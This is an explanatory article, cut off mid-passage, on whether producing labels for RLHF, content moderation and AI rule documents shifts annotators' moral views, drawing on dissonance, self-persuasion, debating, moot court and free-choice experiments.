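# How producing labels changes annotators' own moral views

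## What do annotators do, and which of their views could change?

In data annotation, people judge material such as photographs, social media posts or answers from AI models. Each recorded judgment is called a label, and it can be as short as "harmful" or "answer A is better". An annotator is anyone a company or research group pays or recruits to supply labels. Platforms use labels to decide which posts stay up, and AI developers use them to teach models which answers to give.

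Many labels are moral judgments, or close to it, and developers treat them as evidence of what people value. But the annotators who supply them spend much of the working week judging, endorsing and defending positions, sometimes for months or years. It is an open question whether that work changes their moral views, meaning what they hold to be right or wrong outside the task. If it does, the labels partly measure an effect of labelling. Collecting more labels from the same people would not fix this, because they would have done more labelling by the time they produced the later ones.

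### A rater, a moderator and an author

A rater is an annotator who compares or scores AI answers. The rater logs in to a contractor's website, often waits for work to appear, and opens a task, typically a user's request and two answers. One task can involve many steps, as in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on whether AI agents leak private information. Each annotator read a short story describing the situation, the user's instruction and two possible actions by the agent. The annotator marked whether each action leaked something sensitive or left out something relevant, chose the better action overall, and typed an explanation of a required minimum length. The screen showed an AI-written comparison of the two actions only after these steps, and the annotator could then revise everything.

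Annotators' hours and pay vary widely. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published by the Communications Workers of America, is based on a survey of 160 US data workers. The median worker had 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour, and two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks. Among workers who had an estimated time for each task, more than half thought it was often too short for accurate work. The publisher is a trade union with a stake in such findings, and the survey describes the lower-paid end of the trade. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes higher-paid lawyers, programmers and journalists who train models at rates that reach $150 an hour or more.

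The rater's choices feed a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rated highly. All the leading laboratories use it, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), though their exact procedures are hard to pin down. In its simplest form, as Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets it out, the method has four steps:

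1. Comparison: raters rank several answers to the same request by some criterion, such as which is less harmful.
2. Aggregation: where several raters judged the same answers, the developers combine their judgments, for instance by majority.
3. Reward model: from the combined rankings the developers train a second model, which predicts what people will prefer and can put a score on an answer that no rater has seen.
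4. Training: the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of its InstructGPT models, is old, but few later accounts are as detailed. About 40 contractors supplied the training judgments. For each request, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one person's outlook over a few minutes could enter the data 36 times. The last training step used about 31,000 requests with no human labels, and the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors.

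Content moderators check posts flagged by software against a platform's written rules and decide whether they break them. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) describes thousands of complex decisions, made under policies that keep changing. According to *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), much of this workforce is outsourced and judges posts by the law as well as by the platform's policies. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) surveyed 19 moderators in the United States, who worked about 38 hours a week and spent an average of 4.7 hours a day sorting images that could distress them. Seventeen of them handled material showing the physical or sexual abuse of children. The group was very small and comparatively well placed, since eight worked directly for a major technology company and more than half earned at least $90,000 a year. The daily exposure of outsourced moderators could well be different.

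Companies are replacing some of these workers with AI. Meta has said that AI already does half of its content review, and it plans to replace most of its reviewers, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. TikTok is making similar cuts, as Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*. Developers training models can also now use comparisons from an AI evaluator instead of a person, or reward answers that a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many systems still keep some human supervision as an anchor. If fewer people provide that supervision, a change in any one person's views presumably has a larger effect.

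The third job is writing a constitution, a statement of the values and rules that developers want an AI model to follow. In Constitutional AI, people choose the principles, and a language model uses them to compare answers in place of raters. In Collective Constitutional AI, a variant that Coyne describes, the developers let an outside body choose the principles, picked for instance because it is representative. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is another public rule document for models. It opens with the goals and trade-offs behind the rules, and the company has committed to keep revising it in response to feedback.

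Such documents show the finished rule and little of the drafting, but the work is not hard to imagine. An author takes a contested case, such as a user asking for a joke about a man in a wheelchair, and drafts a principle that would settle it. The author then tests the principle on similar cases, writes down a reason for it, and answers colleagues who object. If users later complain, the author defends the principle again or rewrites it. A model can apply that principle to any number of comparisons, whereas a rater's judgment covers only the answers to one request.

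### Five acts

The three jobs mix five acts, which need to be considered separately because each could affect a person differently and psychologists have mostly studied them one at a time.

Moderators spend most of the day reading and viewing material, much of it of a kind that other people rarely see. Raters see less of the worst material, but they read a great deal of fluent text that argues for one position or another.

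Raters also choose, and they usually have to choose even if they had no view beforehand. A choice can take a single click, but justifying it takes more work because the annotator has to find an argument for the answer they have committed to. Some tasks don't require a justification, but others do. Turing, for example, advertises a post in which the worker compares AI responses and supplies "clear, detailed, and well-reasoned evaluation feedback".

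Most of a moderator's decisions, and a good part of a rater's, involve applying someone else's rule. The news site Futurism reported on safety guidelines from Surge AI, a company that hires contractors to train language models. Under these guidelines, a chatbot should refuse to write an essay accusing gay people of pushing an agenda, but it could supply a joke about gay people if the joke was not insulting and put nobody at risk. Surge AI said the document was several years old and purely for internal research. An annotator can apply such a rule faithfully while thinking it too strict or too lax. The label then records the company's moral view rather than the annotator's. OpenAI's researchers wanted roughly this in 2022. They wrote the instructions, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room and, as Coyne notes, counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers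 less than 75% of the time.

Finally, some annotators write model answers. The InstructGPT contractors wrote replies for the model to imitate, and these made up a large part of the first training set, which covered about 13,000 requests. A person who writes a tactful refusal, or a fair-minded reply on a subject they feel strongly about, has to put the position into their own words. People who write constitutions do the same at greater length and in front of colleagues.

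### One joke in March and in September

Suppose a rater marks a joke about a disabled man as harmful in March, then marks the same joke as not harmful in September. This is drift, a change over time in how one person judges the same kind of item, whatever the cause. At least four things may have changed.

When a rater labels the same joke differently in March and September, the change may be limited to that one answer. The rater may have been tired in September, misread the punchline, or hit the wrong key, and would give the March answer again if asked an hour later.

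The change may be in the rater's threshold for calling something "harmful". In that case, after six months of much crueller material, the rater still finds a joke as unkind as before but now keeps the word "harmful" for worse things.

A factual belief may have changed. Calling a joke harmful is partly a prediction about its effect on people, and the rater may have come to think that most disabled listeners aren't bothered by such jokes, or that the jokes don't affect how others treat disabled people. The rater still believes, as before, that one should not hurt people. Early on, OpenAI's researchers stopped asking their contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because the question required too much speculation about how someone would use the answer. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the answer denigrates a protected class.

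Alternatively, the rater's moral view itself may have changed. In that case, the rater thought in March that it was wrong to mock people for a disability, but no longer thought so in September, either at work or at home.

The rater's labels could also change even if the rater had not. The company may have rewritten its guideline in June so that jokes count as harmful only when they call for mistreatment, and the rater followed the new text.

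A rater who labels a joke "harmful" in March and "not harmful" in September may have been inattentive, followed a new guideline, shifted their threshold or changed their moral view. Having more labels helps with some of this. Careless slips tend to go in both directions and partly cancel out over many items, and researchers can look up when a guideline changed. But no number of harmful-or-not labels can distinguish a shifted threshold from a change in how offensive the jokes seem. Suppose the rater privately scores each joke's offensiveness from 0 to 100 and labels those above 50 harmful. If the threshold rises to 60, the jokes between 50 and 60 change label. The same jokes change label if the threshold stays at 50 but every joke seems ten points less offensive. The rater's moral view is intact in the first case and may well have changed in the second. To tell the two apart, a researcher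 needs evidence other than the labels, such as the rater's personal answer to a question about mocking disabled people.

The cause of a change in labels matters because different causes need different remedies. A developer can outvote a careless label with other raters' labels, redo labels that predate a new guideline, and correct a shifted threshold with reference examples, but these remedies don't restore a rater's earlier moral conviction. It isn't obvious that the developer should try to restore it, because the rater may have learned something. Much also depends on whether the developer wants raters to extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence, or decide with some authority of their own.

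Labelling can change an annotator's view only if the annotator already had one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that this can be assumed. RLHF assumes that each annotator has a preference about an answer and that the task captures it, but decades of survey research have found that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In two collections of ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This is good evidence that unstable answers affect the result, but not that labelling made them unstable. If an annotator had no view to begin with, the work may have given them one.

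Published data seldom allow even simpler checks. Most major RLHF papers report no statistic on agreement between annotators, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). OpenAI's 2022 paper does, and its trained contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. When two careful people differ on a quarter of the comparisons, one reversed label from one rater is unremarkable. A change caused by the work would have to appear as a pattern across many items and many people.

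### How large is a small change?

Psychologists commonly report the size of such a pattern as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far individual cases typically lie from their average). For example, if journey times on two bus routes to the same office both have a standard deviation of ten minutes, and the second route takes two minutes longer on average, d is two divided by ten, or 0.2, which researchers usually call small. The passenger on the slower route would have the longer journey on about 56 mornings in 100, barely more than half, though someone who logged the times for a year would probably notice the difference. If the gap were eight minutes, d would be 0.8, usually called large, and the slower route would take longer on about 71 mornings in 100.

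The two groups could also be people who have rated for six months and similar people who did other work. If both groups answer a questionnaire on jokes about disability, scored from 0 to 100, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a d of 0.2 is a gap of four points. Ghafouri and colleagues moved their averages by 13 points, more than three times as much, just by leaving out some annotators, so a real but small change in moral views could easily go unnoticed in ordinary labelling data.

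## Does arguing for a position change what people believe?

Raters who justify their choices have to argue for positions, as do people who write rules for AI models, and arguing for a position might change what they believe.

Psychologists have studied the question since the 1950s. In 1954 Irving Janis and Bert King published an experiment in which people argued an assigned side in a role play, and their own opinions moved towards that side. Five years later Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a boring task and then paid them either $1 or $20 to try to convince somebody else that it was enjoyable. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) gives the results on a scale from −5 to 5. People paid $1 rated the task 1.8 points more interesting than people paid nothing did, but being paid $20 raised the rating by only 0.4 points. Each comparison involved just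 40 people, but the result was striking because one would expect a bigger reward to change opinions more.

In a procedure called induced compliance, researchers get people to say or do something that goes against their own view, then ask them for their view again. In the most common version, students write a short counterattitudinal essay, which argues against what they think.

### Three explanations

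Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding or acting on inconsistent ideas. A person who found the task dull but has just called it fun has two ideas that clash. They can't take back what they said, but they can decide that the task wasn't so dull. A $20 payment removes much of the clash, since they can say they did it for the money. An order from the experimenter gives them a similar excuse.

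In the 1960s Daryl Bem proposed instead that people often work out what they think by looking at what they do, much as they would work out what a stranger thinks. A stranger who praises a task for $1 presumably likes it, whereas one who praises it for $20 may just want the money. Bem's self-perception theory leads to the same predictions about pay and choice without assuming that people feel any discomfort.

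The third explanation, self-persuasion, is that people's own arguments convince them. Someone who has to defend a tuition increase thinks of reasons for it, finds a few of them rather good, and doesn't spend the same effort on reasons against it. On this explanation, it should make no difference whether the person volunteered, and good pay might even increase the change in belief if it makes people try harder.

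| Explanation | Large payment | No choice about writing | Arguments come easily | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | Less change | Less change | No clear prediction | Drives the change |
| Self-perception | Less change | Less change | Perhaps more change, if ease looks like agreement | Not needed |
| Self-persuasion | As much change, or more | As much change | More change | Not needed |

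Annotators' pay and guidelines give them an obvious outside reason for what they write, which should protect their own views to some extent if dissonance or self-perception is the right account, but not if self-persuasion is.

### A test in 39 laboratories

After the 1960s most researchers varied students' choice rather than their pay. They reminded some students that they were free to refuse to write the essay and told others to write it. Researchers usually found that the students who felt free changed their views more, and textbooks presented this as a basic fact about dissonance.

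Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran by far the largest test of this question to date, recruiting 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based the procedure on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, and reviewers approved the design and main analyses before anyone collected data.

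At least a week before the experiment, most of the students filled in an online survey that included the statement that their university should raise tuition fees. They answered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). In the laboratory they first did an unrelated task. The computer then told them that a university committee was considering a substantial increase and wanted arguments on both sides. It already had enough arguments against, so it now needed arguments in favour. (Two laboratories used other unpopular policies, such as harder exams.)

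Each student then called over the experimenter, who told those in the free-choice group that taking part was voluntary and had them sign a form saying so. Students in the instructed group were just told to begin. Both groups had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs in favour of higher fees. A third group, also with free choice, wrote a neutral essay on what other topics future committees should look into. Straight afterwards, everyone answered the question about fees again.

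The researchers excluded students who had guessed the study's purpose or would not be at the same university the following year, and one laboratory where more than half the sample dropped out. That left 3,822 people for comparing views after writing and 2,724 for comparing changes in views.

| | Free choice, essay for higher fees | Instructed, essay for higher fees | Free choice, neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
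| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| View on fees before (1–9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| View on fees after (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Students given a free choice ended up with nearly the same views on fees as the instructed students (d = −0.03), even though they felt freer by two points on the nine-point scale. The sample was large enough to give a narrow 95% confidence interval (−0.10 to 0.04), so even a small benefit of choice would probably have shown up.

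The free-choice students who argued for higher fees ended up more favourable to them than those who wrote the neutral essay. The effect was small by the usual labels, with a d of 0.26 for views after writing and 0.31 for the change since the first survey. It was also fairly consistent, as Vaidis and colleagues found no statistically significant variation between laboratories.

The neutral group wrote nothing about fees but also became less opposed, by 0.47 points. Part of the reason may be that the students' first answers were so close to the bottom of the scale that they had little room to move down. They had also just read that a committee was taking the idea seriously. Whatever the cause, it presumably affected the other two groups as well. A researcher who compared only the essay writers' answers before and after would have attributed a full point of change to the essay, which can account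 for about half a point at most. The same mistake is easy to make with annotators. If a company surveyed its raters in March and September and found a change, some of that change might have occurred in anyone who answered the same survey twice.

The essays also did not convert many people. The average writer began strongly opposed and ended slightly less so, at 2.6, still far below the midpoint of 5.

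The students' feelings help a little in choosing between the explanations. Those who argued for higher fees reported more discomfort and clearly more inner conflict than the neutral group, which Bem's account doesn't predict. But if discomfort drove the change, the most uncomfortable writers should have changed most, and in the free-choice group they changed least. This isn't decisive, because students with the firmest views may have both felt worse about the essay and held on to their views, and students who had already softened may have remembered less discomfort when asked. Vaidis and colleagues did not plan these analyses in advance and treat them cautiously. They think either self-persuasion or a version of dissonance theory based on inconsistency rather than choice could explain the results. Self-persuasion seems the simpler explanation, since choice never had a role in it.

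The experiment, though, had no group that read somebody else's arguments for higher fees without writing any. It therefore can't separate the effect of producing arguments from that of spending five minutes thinking about one side. This gap matters for annotation because raters do plenty of both.

### Why the earlier effects were larger

Two earlier meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, estimated the effect of induced compliance at d = 0.81 and d = 0.51. The 1983 experiment that served as the model found a much larger effect, d = 2.40. In the new results, the effect of free choice is close to zero, and the effect of writing itself is roughly a third of the higher pooled estimate and a little over half of the lower one.

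Small samples are a likely reason. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 104 earlier studies that used the essay task and varied how much choice participants had. The median study had 13.5 people per group, and the 1983 experiment had 10. An 80% chance of detecting a typical effect in social psychology requires about 86 people per group, and none of the 104 studies had that many. With only ten or fifteen people per group, a difference must be very large to be statistically significant. If journals mostly print significant results, the published effects will be too large on average, even if every researcher is honest.

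The older studies also tended to drop students who refused to write the essay or slipped in arguments for their own side. This could remove about a fifth of a group. The students who refuse are likely to have the strongest views and to be the least likely to change them, so leaving them out makes the essay's effect look larger. Vaidis and colleagues kept such students in their main analysis, then repeated it without them and got much the same result.

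Defenders of the theory replied in published commentaries, which Sleegers and colleagues answer point by point. Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones noted that the instructed students rated their freedom to decline at 4.44, close to the middle of the scale and higher than in most earlier studies. These students may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too, so both groups would change equally and the comparison would show no difference. They also suggested that masks and other pandemic precautions gave students something else to blame for their discomfort, that the essays were too long, and that the unrelated task at the start weakened the effect.

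The reply on freedom is only partly satisfying. Sleegers and colleagues found nine earlier studies that reported support for the theory even though their instructed groups had felt even freer. If those studies are trustworthy, the objection can't be the full explanation, but Sleegers and colleagues also describe the literature as badly underpowered. Their other answers are stronger. If students had blamed their discomfort on the pandemic, the effect of writing should have disappeared along with the effect of choice, and it did not. And if a short task beforehand is enough to eliminate dissonance, it's hard to see when dissonance would occur in ordinary life, where people have nearly always just been doing something else.

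Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for higher fees, those who felt freer had changed their views more. This correlation could arise because students with strong views both felt more constrained and changed less. A third commentary, by Cyrus-Lai and colleagues, was more sympathetic to the replication and pointed out that the usual explanations for a failed replication, such as an unsuitable setting or inexpert experimenters, have little empirical support.

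Sleegers and colleagues do not claim to have refuted dissonance theory, and they tested only one of its procedures. The dispute over choice matters less for annotators than for theorists, because both sides accept that writing the essay also shifted views on fees in the instructed group. So there is no longer good reason to assume that an annotator's views are safe because the company told them what to argue. Someone who feels they have no choice at all, because they need the job, may still react differently from a student who rates their freedom at 4.44. The replication didn't vary pay in a controlled way, so the idea that a good wage protects people still rests largely on small, old experiments like the one comparing $1 and $20.

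### Debaters who argue the side they drew

A five-minute student essay is very different from skilled work with something at stake. Schwardmann and colleagues found a closer match in international debating competitions, where people come to argue and are randomly assigned a side. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments, two in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021.

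In each round the organisers announced a motion, for example that the EU should not have introduced freedom of movement. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, without doing any research, and then debated for about an hour. The researchers surveyed them just before and just after the debate. Everybody knew the sides were assigned at random, so nobody could take their side as a hint about which was right. In a laboratory, by contrast, people may suspect that the experimenter chose the position for its merits.

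The researchers used three measures. Debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, each of which would help one side if true. They also estimated the probability that their side's teams would win most of the other debates on the same motion, so their own skill would not affect the answer. They then divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and a charity connected with one side. Accurate answers on the first two measures raised their chance of a cash prize.

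Before anyone had spoken, the two sides were already about 7 percentage points apart on the facts (0.26 standard deviations) and 6 points apart on who would win (0.23). Their charity allocations hardly differed (0.05), though a small gap appeared after the debate.

These figures are close to the 0.26 from the tuition experiment, but they measure the gap between two groups who argued opposite sides, while the tuition experiment made its comparison with students who had argued for neither side. At the online tournaments, the judges, who had no side, also answered the factual questions. Their average fell between those of the two teams, so each side had moved by only part of the gap. Compared with taking no side, being assigned one may have shifted a typical debater by closer to an eighth of a standard deviation.

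Averaged over the three measures, the effect was about 21% as large as the average effect in seven laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues collected. They suspect the laboratory effects are larger because journals favour large effects and researchers pick topics on which people are easy to move. The effect did vary by topic. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average across motions, while some motions showed no sign of an effect.

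Hearing the other side for an hour did little to close the gap between the two sides. The debaters did listen, since they could name more opposing arguments afterwards (3.5 on average, up from 2.8). But the gap on the facts narrowed only slightly, the gap in confidence widened slightly, and neither change was statistically significant.

The gap in factual beliefs was about 10 points among less experienced debaters and about 4 among those with more than the median years of experience. This doesn't prove that practice protects people, since those who are easily persuaded by their own arguments may give up debating sooner. Experience made no difference to debaters' confidence in their side. At the online tournaments, the researchers also raised the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 on randomly chosen questions. The larger prize had no visible effect on factual beliefs. The gap in confidence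 fell from about 9 points to 5, but a drop of that size could easily have been due to chance.

Knowing about the effect didn't prevent it either. The judges, most of them experienced debaters, predicted its average size on the two belief measures quite well. So a warning in an annotator's training material probably wouldn't achieve much by itself.

The surveys also give some evidence of how arguing for a position changes beliefs. During preparation, debaters thought of nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other. In a statistical analysis, this imbalance accounted for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence, which fits self-persuasion as at least part of the explanation. Annotators who are asked only why answer A is better may likewise look for reasons on one side. Asking them for the best points of both answers might avoid this.

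The change lasted at least a day. On the second day of the online tournaments, debaters again answered factual questions about earlier motions in the final survey, and the effect was still about 80% as large as it had been just after the debate. They had argued about at least one unrelated motion in between. The tournaments ended after two days, so it is unknown how much longer the effect would last.

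Over a season, though, a debater argues for and against many different positions, so many of the small shifts may cancel out. A rater who justifies hundreds of labels under one guideline always argues for the same side. This may matter, because in the debates, differences between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters on the facts shrank during the hour, while differences between the assigned sides persisted. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that a disagreement lasts when people have to keep arguing their side of it.

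### Law students and their clients

In a moot court, law students argue an invented or real case before mock judges. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, surveyed students after moot court competitions at four American law schools. The students overwhelmingly thought that the law favoured the side they had argued, although they had not chosen it. Writing instructors tended to rate the most overconfident students lower as advocates. That goes against the common idea that believing in a case makes people argue it better, and the debating study, if anything, points weakly the other way.

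These students had typically put more than 30 hours into the case over several weeks, which is closer to an annotator's experience than a five-minute essay. But much less time may be enough. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020), 391 law students held a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading, each assigned to represent the government, represent the defendant, or act as judge. Afterwards they predicted who would win the real case. About 50% of those who had argued for the government expected it to win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. Most of them had learned their role no more than 40 minutes earlier.

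In one semester the students got their roles five days ahead and had much more to read. The gap was 29 percentage points, practically the same as in the other semesters, though it should have been wider if the bias grew steadily with time spent on a side. This is weak evidence, because only 75 students took part that semester and the margin of error was 26 points either way. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that six months of arguing has a hundred times the effect of an afternoon. Perhaps most of the change happens early, when a person first looks for reasons, and later repetition mainly maintains it.

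In two of the semesters, Spamann also reminded a random half of the students that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. In the classes that got their roles on the day, the gap was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it. He could not detect a real difference between the two. Many companies' instructions to annotators to "be objective" are no stronger than this reminder.

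More specific instructions may work better, but apparently not for every kind of judgment. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, randomly assigned 468 law students to represent one side in a simulated injury claim. The students predicted what a court would award and judged what settlement would be fair. Half of them first had to list the weaknesses of their own case. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in their predictions but did not eliminate the bias in what they considered fair. Both biases were stronger among students with a high need for closure, who prefer any clear answer to an ambiguous one.

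### Do moral views move as well?

Judgments of fairness are about the closest these experiments come to measuring moral views. A view on tuition fees is an opinion about policy, and students have a financial stake in it. Some of the debaters' motions were plainly moral, such as whether the weaker side in a war may deliberately harm civilians, but the researchers asked the debaters about facts and chances of winning, not whether harming civilians was wrong. A change in these answers is a change in factual belief, and the debaters' moral views may have stayed the same.

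The debaters' charity decisions are more telling, since people had to give money to a cause or withhold it. Before the debates, a debater's assigned side barely affected these decisions, and the debater's own politics affected them nearly four times as much. The assigned side affected factual beliefs more than politics did. This may mean that preparing a case for 15 minutes can change what people think is true without much changing what they care about. However, the charity question came last in a hurried survey, and the assigned side did have a modest effect on charity decisions at the in-person tournaments, where supervision was stricter.

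Fairness judgments moved more readily. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues, people negotiated over a fictitious lawsuit. Those who knew their side before they read the file disagreed far more about a fair settlement than those who learned it afterwards (d = 1.09). According to Schwardmann and colleagues, a later replication found a smaller but still considerable difference of 0.65. The participants played the parties themselves and had something to gain, which annotators normally don't. And "fair" in a damages claim may mean little more than "what a reasonable court would give". Even so, the experiment makes it hard to argue that advocacy can't change a judgment just because it is expressed in moral language.

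Researchers have separately studied whether people hold more firmly to views they regard as moral. A view counts as moral if the person holding it sees it that way, whatever the topic. Two people may both oppose eating meat, one because they think meat production is wrong and the other because they dislike the taste. In five studies, psychologists asked 1,395 people about 19 topics, including alcohol, gun control and same-sex marriage, and asked them again between two days and two months later. People who saw a view as moral gave more consistent answers. Two people who were ten points apart in the first survey would typically be about 8.5 points apart in the second if their views were strongly moral, and about 7.3 if not. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for how certain people were, but it varied a lot between topics and was reversed for a few, such as recycling.

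In surveys, moral conviction is associated with somewhat steadier views, but nobody in those surveys had to argue against what they believed, so the results don't show whether conviction helps people resist pressure. The evidence on resistance to pressure is mixed. In some experiments, people with moral convictions gave way less to a group that disagreed with them, and leading people to see an existing view as a moral one made it harder to change. Other researchers who studied several topics found no link between conviction and resistance.

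The effect may depend on the kind of argument. People with moral convictions resisted practical messages more than other people did, but they showed no extra resistance to messages about right and wrong. Those messages came from someone else, and it isn't known whether the same holds for arguments people write themselves. If it does, that is a problem for the jobs considered here, because an annotator explaining why a joke about a disabled man is acceptable, or someone writing a rule about such jokes, will usually write about harm, intention and respect.

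These experiments don't show whether changed views last. The students in the tuition experiment answered within minutes of finishing their essays, when it would have felt odd to contradict what they had just typed. The law students in the classroom experiment made their predictions right after the argument. The longest follow-up, on the debaters' factual beliefs, was one day. An annotator's changed moral view would have to last longer than that, through time away from work and arguments with friends who have never seen the guideline.

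## Does choosing an answer change what people prefer?

In most labelling, raters choose between answers, often without writing down why. If choosing an answer is enough to make a rater like it more, labelling could change preferences even in jobs that never require a justification.

Psychologists have studied this since 1956, when Jack Brehm introduced a procedure they call the free-choice paradigm. As Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, describe it, the procedure has three steps:

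1. Participants rate a set of items, such as posters or music albums, by how much they like them.
2. They choose between two items that they rated about equally.
3. They rate all the items again.

After making a choice, people on average like the chosen item more and the rejected one less. Researchers later reported this widening gap in patients with amnesia, four-year-old children and capuchin monkeys. Cognitive dissonance would explain it, since turning down a poster they like makes people uncomfortable, and liking it less eases the discomfort. Self-perception would also explain it, if people reason that they must like a poster because they picked it.

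### A gap without any change

Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the gap would appear even if choosing did not change anyone's preferences. They assumed only that ratings and choices both depend partly on what people like, and that ratings are not perfectly accurate.

Suppose a woman rates two posters 6 out of 10 each. She actually likes the first one more, and accurate ratings would have been 7 and 5. When she has to choose, she takes the first. The next time she rates them, she happens to be accurate and gives them 7 and 5.

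| | True liking throughout | First rating | Choice | Second rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First poster | 7 | 6 | Chosen | 7 | +1 |
| Second poster | 5 | 6 | Rejected | 5 | −1 |

The gap has grown from 0 to 2 points, though she likes each poster as much as before. Her choice revealed a preference that her first ratings didn't show.

Such errors do not cancel out over many people in a free-choice experiment, because the researcher subtracts the rejected poster's rating from the chosen one's. Suppose a second woman has the opposite tastes, so that her ratings go from 6 and 6 to 5 and 7. Both women's gaps have then changed by +2. If the researcher instead always subtracted the second poster's rating from the first poster's, the changes would be +2 and −2, which average zero.

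Comparing choosers with people who rated the items twice without choosing did not solve the problem. Researchers usually excluded the choosers who picked the item they had rated lower, about a quarter of the total. These people's first ratings were the most likely to be wrong, but researchers could not exclude similar people from the other group because that group made no choices.

The same mistake can occur with choices instead of ratings. In one experiment, children and monkeys chose between two items they seemed to like equally, then between the rejected item and a third. They took the rejected item less than half the time, as if rejecting it had made it less attractive. Chen and Risen use an example with an apple, a banana and a cherry to show why half is the wrong benchmark. If a monkey prefers apple to banana, it can rank the three fruits in only three ways: apple, banana, cherry; apple,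 cherry, banana; or cherry, apple, banana. Banana ranks above cherry in only one of them, so monkeys with fixed tastes should take the banana about a third of the time.

To test their argument, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints, then rank them again. Everyone chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, but half made this choice before the second ranking and half after it. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places among students who chose before re-ranking, and by 1.75 places among those who chose afterward. A choice that students had not yet made can't have caused the 1.75-place shift, and the difference between the two groups could easily have been due to chance.

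Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that the theorem behind the argument is incorrect as stated, although it can be recovered in a particular case. This matters for how generally the problem arises, but the 1.75 places were observed and don't depend on the proof.

Izuma and Murayama also reproduced the problem in a computer simulation of people with fixed preferences and slightly inaccurate ratings. The ratings of chosen items still rose relative to those of rejected ones, and the gap was larger for close choices than for easy ones. Dissonance researchers had regarded that pattern as evidence for their theory, since a difficult choice should cause more discomfort, but the simulation produced it without any discomfort.

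An AI developer could make this mistake with its own records. If raters gave two answers equal scores, picked one, and scored both again months later, the chosen answer would probably score higher than the other even if no rater's preferences had changed.

### What is left after the correction

Researchers have since found ways to remove the artefact. One, used by Chen and Risen, is to subtract the gap among people who choose after both ratings from the gap among people who choose between them. Another is to make sure the choice can't reveal a preference. In one experiment that Izuma and Murayama describe, participants thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen had shown meaningless strings of letters. Participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had picked, but not to destinations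 that a computer had picked for them.

Izuma and Murayama pooled four studies with suitable controls and found an effect of d = 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis that had not dealt with the artefact. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, later combined 43 studies free of the artefact, with 2,191 participants, and found d = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no evidence that selective publication explained the result.

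Choosing probably does change preferences, with an effect between small and medium by researchers' usual standards. This estimate calls for some caution because the studies averaged only about 50 participants each. Pooled results from small studies also made the effect of writing essays against one's own views look large until 39 laboratories tested it together. The effect of choosing also doesn't seem to occur everywhere. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered online experiment that found no effect of mere choice on decisions involving risk.

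A rater can come to like an answer more without changing their moral views. These experiments used the same posters before and after the choice, but a rater will rarely see the same two answers again. Suppose a rater picks an answer that politely declines to joke about a disabled man over one that tells the joke. The choice affects the rater's moral views only if they come to favor what the reply stands for, such as the idea that one shouldn't joke about disability, and not only the reply itself. That may be more likely after a thousand similar choices under one guideline, but experiments on single choices between posters or holidays can't show whether it is.

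### Defending a choice one never made

A different kind of experiment gets closer to moral views. Petter Johansson and colleagues first ran it in 2005, using photographs of women's faces. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. But in three of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

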